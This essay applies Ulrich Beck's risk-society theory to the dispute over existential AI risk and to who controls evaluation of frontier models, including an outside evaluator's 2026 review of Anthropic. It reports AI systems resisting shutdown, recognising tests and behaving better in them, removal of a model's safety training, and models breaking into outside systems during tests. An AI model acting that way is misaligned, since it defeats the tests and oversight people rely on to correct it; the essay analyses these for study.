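# Ulrich Beck's risk society and the dispute over who defines AI risk

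## Beck's theory of the risk society and the dispute over AI risk

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) coined the term risk society for a modern society preoccupied with dangers that its own science and industry produce. He developed the idea mainly by studying nuclear power, chemical pollution and, later, climate change. In recent years researchers, companies and governments have publicly debated another human-made danger, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. Nobody can see this danger directly. Most people rely on specialists to describe it, and the specialists disagree. Beck wrote about conflicts of this sort, so his theory may help explain the AI dispute, though he never applied it to AI himself.

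### Beck and his book

Beck grew up in Hanover, studied in Freiburg and Munich, and taught at Münster and Bamberg before holding the chair of sociology at Munich from 1992 to 2014. LMU Munich's *Personal Data*, the university's short biography, also lists him as a member of the commission that the German government appointed in 2011 to evaluate nuclear energy and its alternatives.

Beck's best-known book, *Risikogesellschaft*, came out in 1986, the year a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Social Science Space's obituary, *The Author of Risk Society* (2015), places its publication just before the accident, and Culver, Egner and colleagues (2011), in *Revisiting Risk Society*, date its conception a few years earlier. Chernobyl therefore did not prompt the theory, but it surely helped sales of the book, which reached some 60,000 copies in five years according to the introduction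 to the English translation, *Risk Society* (1992). In *Gegengifte* (1988), Beck examined why nobody answers for industrial dangers. Times Higher Education's *Ulrich Beck, 1944-2015* lists *What Is Globalization?* (1997), *Cosmopolitan Vision* (2004) and *German Europe* (2012) among his later books.

In the preface to *Risk Society*, Beck describes the book as projective social theory and disclaims empirical research and "any methodological safeguards". A resemblance between AI and his description may therefore be illuminating, but it does not confirm a tested theory.

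### Dangers that progress makes

Manufactured uncertainty is Beck's term for danger and ignorance created by technical progress rather than by nature. Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, illustrated it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals used as coolants. In 1974, about forty-five years after CFCs were discovered, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. No one could have suspected this effect when CFCs were invented, so the inventors had no warning. In conversation with Culver and colleagues, Beck remarked that even the best science keeps producing new risks.

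Beck also distinguished risk from catastrophe. He used "risk" to mean a catastrophe that people anticipate, so once it happens, the risk is the next catastrophe they anticipate. One of his examples was nitrogen fertiliser. In 1985 West Germany's council of environmental experts reported that nitrates from fertiliser had barely reached the deep groundwater from which the country drew its drinking water, because the subsoil broke most of them down. The council did not know how the subsoil did this or how long it would continue, and feared that nitrates would reach deeper layers years or decades later. This forecast gave people a reason to act while the deep water was still largely clean.

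If anticipation is what counts, a society may reorganise itself around a danger that never arrives. Beck accepted this. He held that whether the world is objectively safer than it used to be was irrelevant to his argument, since expected disaster compels people to act either way. His theory therefore helps to explain why fear of AI has political effects before any catastrophe, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the fear is sound.

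Reflexive modernization, the third idea, is Beck's term for modern society being forced to confront the effects of its own success. He did not use "reflexive" to mean that society thinks calmly about itself. In the nineteenth century, modernization dissolved feudal society and produced industrial society. Beck argued that it was now dissolving industrial society in turn, through accumulated side effects rather than revolution or collapse. For example, industrial societies used insurance to make the dangers of engineering tolerable, estimating how often accidents occur and paying the victims from a common fund. Technical progress then undermined this arrangement by producing the nuclear power station, which Beck described as neither privately insured nor insurable, with victims who may be born years after the accident and far away from it. Operators do buy cover up to a ceiling, but private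 insurers will not take on the whole of a worst-case loss.

Not everyone accepts that this marks a new age. In a conversation with Beck that he and his colleagues recorded, the historian Lawrence Culver objected that the Cold War fits the definition of a risk society better than climate change does, since for decades people feared that civilisation could vanish at any moment. The objection matters for AI because governments built nuclear arsenals on purpose, knowing what they could do, and not as a side effect of something else. AI's makers also discuss its lethal potential while building it, so it may have more in common with the bomb than with the coolant.

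### What people dispute about AI

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that plan and act over many steps. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Methods for monitoring these models and making them act as their developers intend remain imperfect.

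An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. For AI, the second possibility includes loss of control, where people survive but can no longer correct or switch off the systems that shape their lives. The usual argument starts with how AI is made. Developers train a system on data and feedback instead of writing out its rules, so they cannot simply tell what goals it has acquired. A system can pursue nearly any goal better if it is running, which gives a capable system a reason to resist shutdown or changes to its goals. And if AI can design better AI, capability might grow faster than people can learn to manage it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces this last idea to the "intelligence explosion" that the British statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s.

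Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among those who take the argument furthest. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that regards extinction as the default result of further AI development. Many others hold only that the risk is serious. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models. Some newspapers suspected a public-relations exercise or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Whatever the motive, the company heads' public warning fits poorly with *Risk Society*, where Beck described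 producers who deny a danger for as long as they can and then plead that they neither saw nor wanted it.

Opponents dispute different steps of the argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. Defenders answer that they would not need one, because staying switched on helps a system achieve whatever other goals it has. The two sides then disagree about whether trained systems pursue goals consistently enough for this reasoning to apply. Others have doubted that machines would ever become capable enough. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes one such paper, Ragnar Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. These doubts have weakened as capabilities have grown, but LeCun's objection concerns motives and does not depend on capabilities.

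Other critics object mainly to where attention goes. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* makes this complaint and is also openly sceptical of the extinction threat. It argues that people overestimate the danger of an armed, autonomous AI wiping out humanity and "massively underestimate" algorithms already in use, which erode privacy, spread deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) and support social scoring. *Nature* published a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which is cited in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should assess such risks. The two concerns are compatible, since a person can think extinction possible and deepfakes urgent. The dispute is largely over money, political attention and who gets to speak.

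Some recent work blurs the distinction between them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, which arrive in one overwhelming event, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over more of the work of running economies and states. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for the mechanisms they assume, so even people who accept existential risk from AI disagree about what it would look like.

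### Whether AI risk is a global risk in Beck's sense

In *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in March 2008, Beck defined global risks as those that nobody can confine to one place, calculate, or compensate for. He had climate change, human genetics and terrorism in mind, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from his definitions.

The first feature, delocalization, has a spatial, a temporal and a social side. Hohenemser and Renn report that fallout from Chernobyl reached most parts of the Northern Hemisphere and exposed nearly 400 million people. In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne*, Beck (1987) pictured the cloud drifting over two heavily armed military blocs whose guarded borders could not stop it. Borders would not contain human extinction either. But Beck's definition covers causes as well as consequences, and the most capable AI models come from a few companies with known addresses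 and enormous data centres. In that respect AI resembles a reactor more than car exhaust, although models that anyone can download weaken the comparison. The social side, as Beck meant it, is that long chains of effects make it impossible to say reliably who caused what. This fits gradual disempowerment well but a sudden catastrophe badly, since a single company's model might then be the plain cause.

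Uncalculability fits AI better, perhaps better than it fits nuclear power. In his 1987 article Beck complained that reactor science offers only probable safety, and that its calculations would remain true even if three or four more plants blew up. Reactor engineers can at least draw on operating records and the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Researchers do state personal probabilities of disaster, nicknamed "p(doom)", but these reflect how convinced each researcher is and are not measurements.

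Ignorance this deep does not favour either camp. Beck pointed out that the decision to assume there is no danger rests on not-knowing just as much as the decision to act, and can be just as hazardous. His next example should trouble advocates of precaution. Governments fought the Iraq War of 2003 partly to stop terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, though they could not know whether terrorists would obtain them. Beck warned that the boundary between rationality and hysteria blurs once imagination, suspicion and fear have to supplement experience. Anyone who argues for pausing AI development, or for racing ahead in case a rival gets there first, has to answer that warning.

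AI extinction is the limiting case of a harm that cannot be compensated. Nuclear accidents strained the idea of compensation because some victims are not yet born, but extinction would leave no one to claim compensation or pay it. After a loss of control, people might survive without a court or government able to enforce a remedy. Beck followed the French scholar François Ewald in concluding that prevention has to replace compensation where compensation fails. This failure of compensation is also the main difference between existential risk and the harms that critics want to put first. Money only partly repairs a ruined reputation or a wrongly refused benefit, but the victim can still sue, and the legislature can still change the law.

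### Counter-expertise or expert monopoly

Beck took no position on this dispute and did not write about existential risk from AI. His late work on digital technology dealt with surveillance. In EUROPP's *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), an interview given after Edward Snowden disclosed the reach of American electronic spying, he ranked "digital freedom risk" among the most important risks of modern society. In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, he called it the most fragile of the global risks so far. *Man and Machine* (2013) lists both *Risk Society* and early papers on existential risk in its bibliography, but few publications apply Beck's theory to AI.

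Beck left an account of how people fight over dangers they cannot perceive. Protesters against such a danger need counter-expertise, which is scientific argument that challenges the official scientific account of the danger. Without it, Beck thought, they could not even perceive what they were protesting against. He also thought these fights break scientists' monopoly on deciding what is rational, because no calculation can settle how much danger people ought to accept.

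AI safety, the research and policy field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI, may challenge the experts who speak for a powerful industry, as the scientists of the anti-nuclear movement did, or it may have become the body of experts whose claims everyone else must take on trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, raised its alarm from outside the industry. Frontier developers now employ their own safety researchers, and their chief executives have signed the same warning as their critics.

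It would be evidence of independent counter-expertise if safety researchers obtained data that a developer wanted to keep private, published conclusions that the developer disputed, and thereby changed a decision against its commercial interest. It would also be evidence if people outside the field, such as trade unionists, lawyers or worried parents, could check the field's arguments and use them for their own purposes.

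Other signs would indicate an expert monopoly. The same few companies would build the systems, run the tests and choose the thresholds at which a result becomes alarming. Funding and training would come from a small group, governments would copy that group's definitions into their rules, and people who raised other harms would be told they lacked the competence to judge. Beck has terms for two parts of this. "Relations of definition" are the rules and institutions that settle what counts as a risk, and "subpolitics" refers to decisions that shape society but are made outside parliament and government.

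Job titles prove little either way. Beck spent his career criticising nuclear expertise, then accepted a government's invitation to help judge nuclear power. When a safety finding would delay a product, it is more revealing to see who learns of it, who can check it, and who decides whether the work continues.

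## How experts make an unseen danger known

Londoners in the early nineteenth century could smell that the Thames was foul. Beck repeats a report that sailors who fell in choked on the fumes instead of drowning. People cannot sense radiation, lead or pesticide residues in this way, so those who absorb them find out from somebody with an instrument and have to trust that person about what the reading means. Beck argued in *Risk Society* that a measurement alone does not make a risk. In his view, someone must also say what caused the reading and why people should not have to put up with the exposure, and scientists have no special authority over that last judgement.

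### Measurements, causes and judgements

Beck calls theories, experiments and measuring instruments the "sensory organs" of science, and holds that some hazards become visible only through them. His model case is radiation that alters genes. The victims feel nothing, and the damage may not appear until they have children. He saw from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, that such victims depend completely on experts, who make mistakes and contradict one another.

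Experts also choose what to measure. The West German environmental council that warned about nitrates also stated in its 1985 report that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck replied that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. The council did add that children living near industrial sites sometimes had dangerous concentrations of lead. But it did not compare people by income, occupation or diet, so its report did not show which other groups might be in danger.

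Someone must then link the danger to a cause. Beck imagines a woman breastfeeding her son in suburban Munich. Pesticide in her milk counts as an industrial risk only when somebody connects it with the firms that make farm chemicals and the European rules that push farmers into intensive production. No one can see this connection directly, and Beck cites the philosopher David Hume, who argued that we observe one event following another but never see one cause the other. The choice of cause also determines who has to answer for the damage. Germany's dying forests remained a local problem while people blamed bark beetles, but whole industries had to defend themselves once people blamed air pollution.

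Even when the evidence for a cause is strong, chemistry cannot settle how much pesticide in milk is too much, or whether cheap food justifies any of it. Beck thinks the underlying question is how people wish to live, and he describes statements about risk as the moral statements of a society that puts everything in scientific terms.

Beck concluded that the sciences have lost their monopoly on rationality and that "There is no expert on risk". Taken literally, this is wrong, since a toxicologist plainly knows more about dioxin than most people do. It is easier to defend as the claim that no single profession is competent in measurement, causation and judging what is acceptable. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne give an example that supports this reading in their introduction to the English edition. British farm workers complained that herbicides were harming their health. A government committee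 made up largely of toxicologists consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. After further protests it repeated the finding, but added the condition that manufacturers produce the chemical correctly and workers use it correctly. The workers knew how seldom that happened. Instructions went missing, protective clothing was poor, and people sprayed in bad weather to get the job done. A sound estimate of the danger needed the workers' knowledge of spraying as well as the toxicologists' knowledge of the chemical.

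Beck thought the public still needed scientists. He distinguished "scientific rationality", the specialists' ways of estimating a danger, from "social rationality", the public's reasoning about which dangers are worth accepting. Adapting a line from Kant, he wrote that scientific rationality is empty without social rationality, and social rationality is blind without science.

Later in the book, Beck writes that scientists used to doubt one another freely inside the laboratory but present their results outside it as certain, partly because clients pay for knowledge and not for admitted errors. This became harder when scientists began to study damage that science had helped to cause, because they now criticised one another's work in public. Beck thought science had become more necessary for settling what is true but less sufficient. He welcomed lay people's new ability to judge experts, but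 he also saw that governments and companies can choose the expert whose conclusions suit them. Ministers who fear human extinction from AI and ministers who want to dismiss it can each find a distinguished computer scientist who agrees with them.

### What reactor studies leave out

Beck's main example is the study of reactor safety. Engineers estimate how likely particular accidents are and how much damage each would do. Their estimates cover only dangers that they can quantify and, according to Beck, manage. All other danger is called residual risk. Because nobody has measured it, it may not be as small as the word "residual" suggests.

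Part of the residual risk comes from accidents that engineers failed to imagine. But a reactor study also leaves out questions it was never meant to answer, such as whether civilian nuclear technology will help more countries build bombs, or whether later generations should have to live with decisions they cannot reverse. Opponents of nuclear power cared a great deal about these questions. Beck says this is why the two sides talk past each other.

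Beck's other complaint, that further accidents would never prove the engineers' estimates wrong, is weaker. In *Against Beck* (2006), Campbell and Currie accuse him of misunderstanding and distorting the use of probability, and here they seem to be right. Suppose engineers forecast one serious accident every 25 years across all the world's reactors, and four unconnected accidents then happen in a single year. If the forecast were correct, the chance of this would be about one in ten million. The accidents would not strictly disprove the forecast, but no sensible person would still believe it. *On the critique of Beck's view on risk and risk analysis* (2012) finds the case against Beck strong, though it notes that Campbell and Currie rely on a definition of risk that other researchers dispute.

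Beck's claim does hold for human extinction, however. Whether the danger is tiny or enormous, no living person will ever be able to point to a past case of AI wiping out humanity.

### From thought experiments to tests

The first arguments that AI was dangerous used no instruments. People imagined a machine far more capable than humans, gave it a simple goal such as making paperclips, and reasoned about what it would do. According to one post on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, if someone picked a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some feat far beyond present human ability, such as running a copy of a human brain on a fast computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

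The weak point of the thought experiment is the random pick, because developers do not choose plans at random. They train systems on human data, and the two sides disagree about how far this training rules out the lethal plans. A thought experiment can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe the systems that companies build. In Beck's Munich example, a chemist finds pesticide in milk and somebody then looks for the cause, but with AI, people had a detailed account of the cause before they had anything to measure.

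Experts now have some measurements. Another LessWrong post reports that researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The altered model remained useful but stopped refusing harmful requests. The farm workers' objection therefore applies to a safety test of the original model, because the result holds only if users don't alter the model. Incidents also provide evidence, such as when models under test get into outside computer systems.

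Both posts appear as examples in *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study that David Harket posted on LessWrong and one of the few to apply Beck's theory to AI. The researchers collected 884 posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. After reading a sample closely, they distinguished "abstract" risk, such as a superintelligence that escapes control, from "tangible" risk, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind, and a program labelled each post by the set its wording resembled more. The program's labels matched the human coders' joint verdict on 85% of a sample of 40 posts.

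The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 brought a smaller shift, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the posts the program had classified with the most confidence. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum had not split into two camps.

The study is weaker evidence of a turn towards observation than it may look. At least one of the example sentences for tangible risk names ChatGPT, which nobody could have done before its release, so the program may partly have detected talk of a new product. The tangible posts were also mostly about people misusing AI, so many may have described a different danger rather than offered better evidence for loss of control. Even after ChatGPT's release, about three posts in five were still abstract.

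Lead in drinking water behaves the same whether or not a chemist is measuring it, but an AI model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that similarly detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Its engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn to do the same in training without anybody intending it.

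A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test, and repeating the test will not show which. Bad behaviour is more informative, although a sceptic can reply that the model treated an artificial situation as a game. Researchers can make their tests more realistic, monitor models in ordinary use, or examine what happens inside them. These methods require even more specialised skill, so they make the public more dependent on experts even when they work.

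### What the academic papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly publications, and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

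Many of the papers treated AI as a competitor that would overtake humans. A considerable share defined the dangerous kind of AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without showing how a machine would acquire them. Almost none discussed the chips, money, data centres and politics that AI development depends on. Probabilities and dates were very common. According to the reviewers, one paper estimated that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of existential catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

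Bareis and colleagues think such figures have an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn their authors into experts who seem able to calculate the future. Beck made much the same complaint about the precise figures in reactor studies, although those reassured people, while figures about AI risk mostly alarm them.

The reviewers also suggest questions for readers of these papers. Does the author slide from AI to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) without explaining how one becomes the other? Does the paper present catastrophe as calculable? Does it say who owns the systems? Does the author gain from the attention? These are good questions, and most of them apply to sceptics too.

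The review concludes that the extinction scenarios are speculative "wishful worries" and not plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. Its evidence does not support a conclusion that strong, because a claim can be true even when some arguments for it are bad. The criticism about consciousness does not address the main argument for the danger, which needs only a system that pursues its goals competently. The point about chips and money is stronger, since a real shortage could slow AI development, but capabilities have so far kept growing quickly. The reviewers also excluded developers' reports and forum posts, where researchers publish much of the technical evidence, and they acknowledge that their databases do not cover every view in the field.

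### Two experts and two numbers

Suppose two experts have read the same evidence. One puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at 0.1%, and the other puts it at 10%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8 million on the lower estimate and 800 million on the higher. These figures are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Neither expert predicts either death toll, since in this example AI kills everyone or no one.

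The gap between the estimates matters for policy. Averaged over a hundred years, the lower estimate comes to 80,000 deaths a year and the higher one to 8 million. Road accidents kill a little over a million people a year. By this crude measure, AI is a bigger problem than road traffic under the higher estimate but not the lower one.

Without an accident record, the two experts would need other, very strong evidence to bring their estimates closer. To move from 0.1% to 10%, the optimist would need evidence about 111 times as likely to turn up if extinction is coming as if it is not. The pessimist might consider a test in which a model resists shutdown to be that strong, while the optimist might attribute the same result to the test's design. They would then disagree about what the evidence means for much the same reasons that they disagreed about the danger, which is Beck's point about causal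 interpretation.

Each estimate also depends on reasoning that could be wrong. Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people simplify a decision when they treat an expert's exact probability as known. Experts have made mistakes before, and a rational decision-maker allows for that. Suppose the optimist, who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, is 90% sure of her reasoning and would put the chance at 5% if it turned out to be wrong. Her overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, which is nearly six times her original figure. Most of it comes from the possibility that she has made a mistake. If the pessimist is also 90% sure of his reasoning, and would put the chance at 1% if it were wrong, his estimate only falls from 10% to 9.1%. So doubts about an argument matter most when the argument yields a very small probability, as reassuring arguments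 usually do.

Even if the experts agreed on a probability, they would still have to decide what to count. Multiplying it by 8 billion leaves out everyone not yet born. Some of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed include all possible future generations, and then even a 0.1% probability may outweigh almost every other problem. The calculation also ignores consent, because the expected number of deaths from AI is the same whether all 8 billion people agreed to run the risk or a few companies run it on their behalf. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, Wolff treats the question of when people may impose risks on each other as a fundamental moral one, and he finds current forms of quantified risk assessment inadequate.

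### Whether any chance of annihilation is too large

Beck appears to offer a way to avoid the disagreement over probabilities. He wrote that the probability of an accident, however small, is "too large when one accident means annihilation". If he was right, the two experts don't need to settle their dispute, because 0.1% and 10% are both unacceptable. His premise of annihilation fits AI better than nuclear power, because a reactor accident can ruin a region for generations but does not end humanity.

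Most people in AI safety seem to argue more cautiously than this. A commenter on *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is very common there to hear that even a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of existential catastrophe justifies taking the danger very seriously. That argument depends on the chance being at least 1% or so. It would be much weaker if the chance were one in a trillion, whereas Beck's rule would not change.

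This is also why his rule forbids too much. *Uncertain Risks* (2022) lists catastrophes that people have feared from scientific experiments, including a particle accelerator that collapses the Earth into an ultradense ball of "strange matter". Physicists can give strong reasons to think this will not happen, but if they admit they could be wrong, they cannot put the chance at exactly zero. Under Beck's rule, anyone could stop an experiment by describing a lethal accident that nobody could absolutely rule out.

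Regulators, especially in the United States, have often gone to the other extreme and neglected yearly risks of death below one in a million. If 8 billion people each ran such a risk separately, about 8,000 of them would die every year. If the risk came from a single event that would kill everyone, the average yearly deaths would be the same, but nobody would die until the event happened, and then everyone would. Beck was right that these situations are different and that an average doesn't show the difference, but that doesn't make the size of the chance irrelevant.

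His rule also gives no guidance if doing nothing is dangerous too. Suppose an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, and advanced AI would help to prevent it. Building AI and not building it then both carry some chance of annihilation, so the rule forbids both, and people have to compare probabilities again. Suppose building advanced AI now carries a 1% chance of extinction, and waiting ten years would cut this to 0.5% but add 0.1% from pandemics. Waiting is safer, at roughly 0.6%. If the pandemics added 0.6% instead, waiting would be slightly more dangerous. People who want to build quickly therefore need to estimate the risks of delay, not just mention them, and their estimate will rest on evidence as thin as their opponents'.

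Beck faced this problem as a member of the German government's Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply in 2011. Its report describes a basic conflict between "categorical rejection" of nuclear power and a "relativising assessment". Categorical opponents thought the possibility of catastrophe, however small, ruled out nuclear power. The others wanted to weigh its dangers against those of other energy sources. The commission did not have to decide who was right, because both sides could support closing the reactors if Germany had less dangerous ways to produce electricity. A strict rule requires little sacrifice when a safer substitute is available, but it is much less clear whether narrower and more controllable AI could supply most of the benefits people hope for from the most advanced systems.

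Elsewhere in *Risk Society* Beck proposed a more workable test. Since people always make mistakes, he argued, they should choose technologies that leave room to discover and correct those mistakes. He objected to nuclear power because its waste commits people for generations and it requires its operators never to make a mistake. The test does not require an exact probability, and it permits most experiments. Applied to AI, it favours a model that a company runs on its own computers, and can withdraw, over one that anybody can download and keep.

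But somebody has to recognise the irreversible step before anyone takes it. With AI, that step might be training or releasing a system that can resist correction, and people with access to the model and the skill to test it are best placed to notice.

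## Who has the power to define AI risk

Somebody has to decide who may test an AI model, what the testers can publish and which result is alarming enough to stop work. Beck called such arrangements "relations of definition" and regarded them as a form of power over everyone exposed to a danger. In late 2026, frontier AI companies control most of these arrangements for their own systems, but outside evaluators have more access than they used to, and the European Union has new legal powers to demand information.

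### Beck's borrowing from Marx

Karl Marx used "relations of production" for the arrangement in which a few people own the factories and machines and everyone else has to work for them. The owners decide what the factories make and keep the profit. In *World at Risk*, Beck argued that "relations of definition" play the same part in a risk society. They determine what counts as a risk, who must prove it, and who is responsible. For example, a pesticide maker would have an advantage over a sick farm worker, even if all its safety tests were honest, if it ran those tests, kept the results, and won any lawsuit in which the worker could not prove which chemical caused the illness.

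Beck thought that a risk presupposes a decision. He saw a "radical asymmetry" between those who take, define and profit from risks and those who suffer the side effects without having had a say.

The comparison with Marx has limits. A mill owner can run the mill whatever the weavers think of it, but a company that calls its product safe needs regulators and customers to believe it. Information can also be copied, so one leak can end a monopoly on it. But the comparison fits AI better than it fits Beck's own examples in one respect. A government chemist can measure nitrates in a well without the fertiliser maker's permission, but nobody outside a frontier AI developer can test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access.

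Beck proposed four groups of questions for studying relations of definition:

1. Who determines how dangerous a product is, and who is responsible: the people who produce the danger, those who benefit from it, or those it may harm?
2. What do people know about the causes, who sets the rules for recognising a cause, and who can demand what information from whom?
3. What counts as proof when all the knowledge is disputed and probabilistic?
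4. Who decides on compensation and precaution, and how far should the people most affected help to write the rules?

### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

One case from autumn 2026 raises all four. Anthropic uses its AI models to help develop their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to manage them, so the company's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

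METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks investigating how fast Anthropic's AI research and development was progressing. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

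### Who judges the danger

Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds most of the relevant data and decides when the threshold has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. A model might become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress might double. The doubling counts only if Anthropic observes or expects it, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration seems likely.

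Other frontier developers have written similar policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management in other high-risk industries. They note that legislators increasingly build these policies into reporting requirements, so a company may help to write the standard by which a government later judges it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the early choice of criteria determines which harms an organisation emphasises, whom it consults and how much risk it accepts.

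Outside evaluators can disagree with a company's judgement but cannot overrule it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic project and did not see the unredacted report. On November 6, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Her conclusion had no formal effect because the policy left that judgement to Anthropic.

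Governments have more authority, at least in Europe. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes serious harm to public safety or to society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission decides. Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

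Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Loss of control is among the risks that signatories must always assess, but each signatory proposes and justifies its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. European officials have therefore accepted loss of control as a danger that companies must examine, but the companies judge first how much of it to tolerate.

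### Who can demand information

METR called its access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

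But METR had all this by Anthropic's permission. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

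Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, forecasts for future models, Zinner reports, and an analysis of bottlenecks. These are directly relevant to the threshold, since one of its conditions is that the acceleration looks likely to continue.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not need a company's permission to examine one. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

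These powers may not cover the events that METR studied. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. An unreleased model could spend months helping to build its successor while the public still uses an older one. The Commission might argue that such work affects the risks of models already on sale, and a company might reply that it is exempt research. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over break-ins during tests, which may force a decision on whether the exemption applies.

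In the United States, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. American securities law already requires a company to warn share buyers about material risks. Anthropic revised the relevant warning twice in about two weeks. On October 26 it said that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and by November 10 it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone could read the filing, but the law that requires it exists to protect people who might lose money on the shares.

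The wider public has weaker rights to information. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, which may help an author who suspects that a company copied their book. The Act does not entitle that author to see the company's forecasts of how soon AI will take over its research.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This argument is serious because competitors could have copied Anthropic's methods if METR had published a detailed account of how the company sped up its research, and the report might then have worsened the danger METR was investigating. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that malicious actors could use some of the company's safety information. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators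 deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share.

Sharing a developer's secrets even with trusted evaluators carries some danger, because each additional organisation that holds them gives thieves another target. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening that METR had left by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive.

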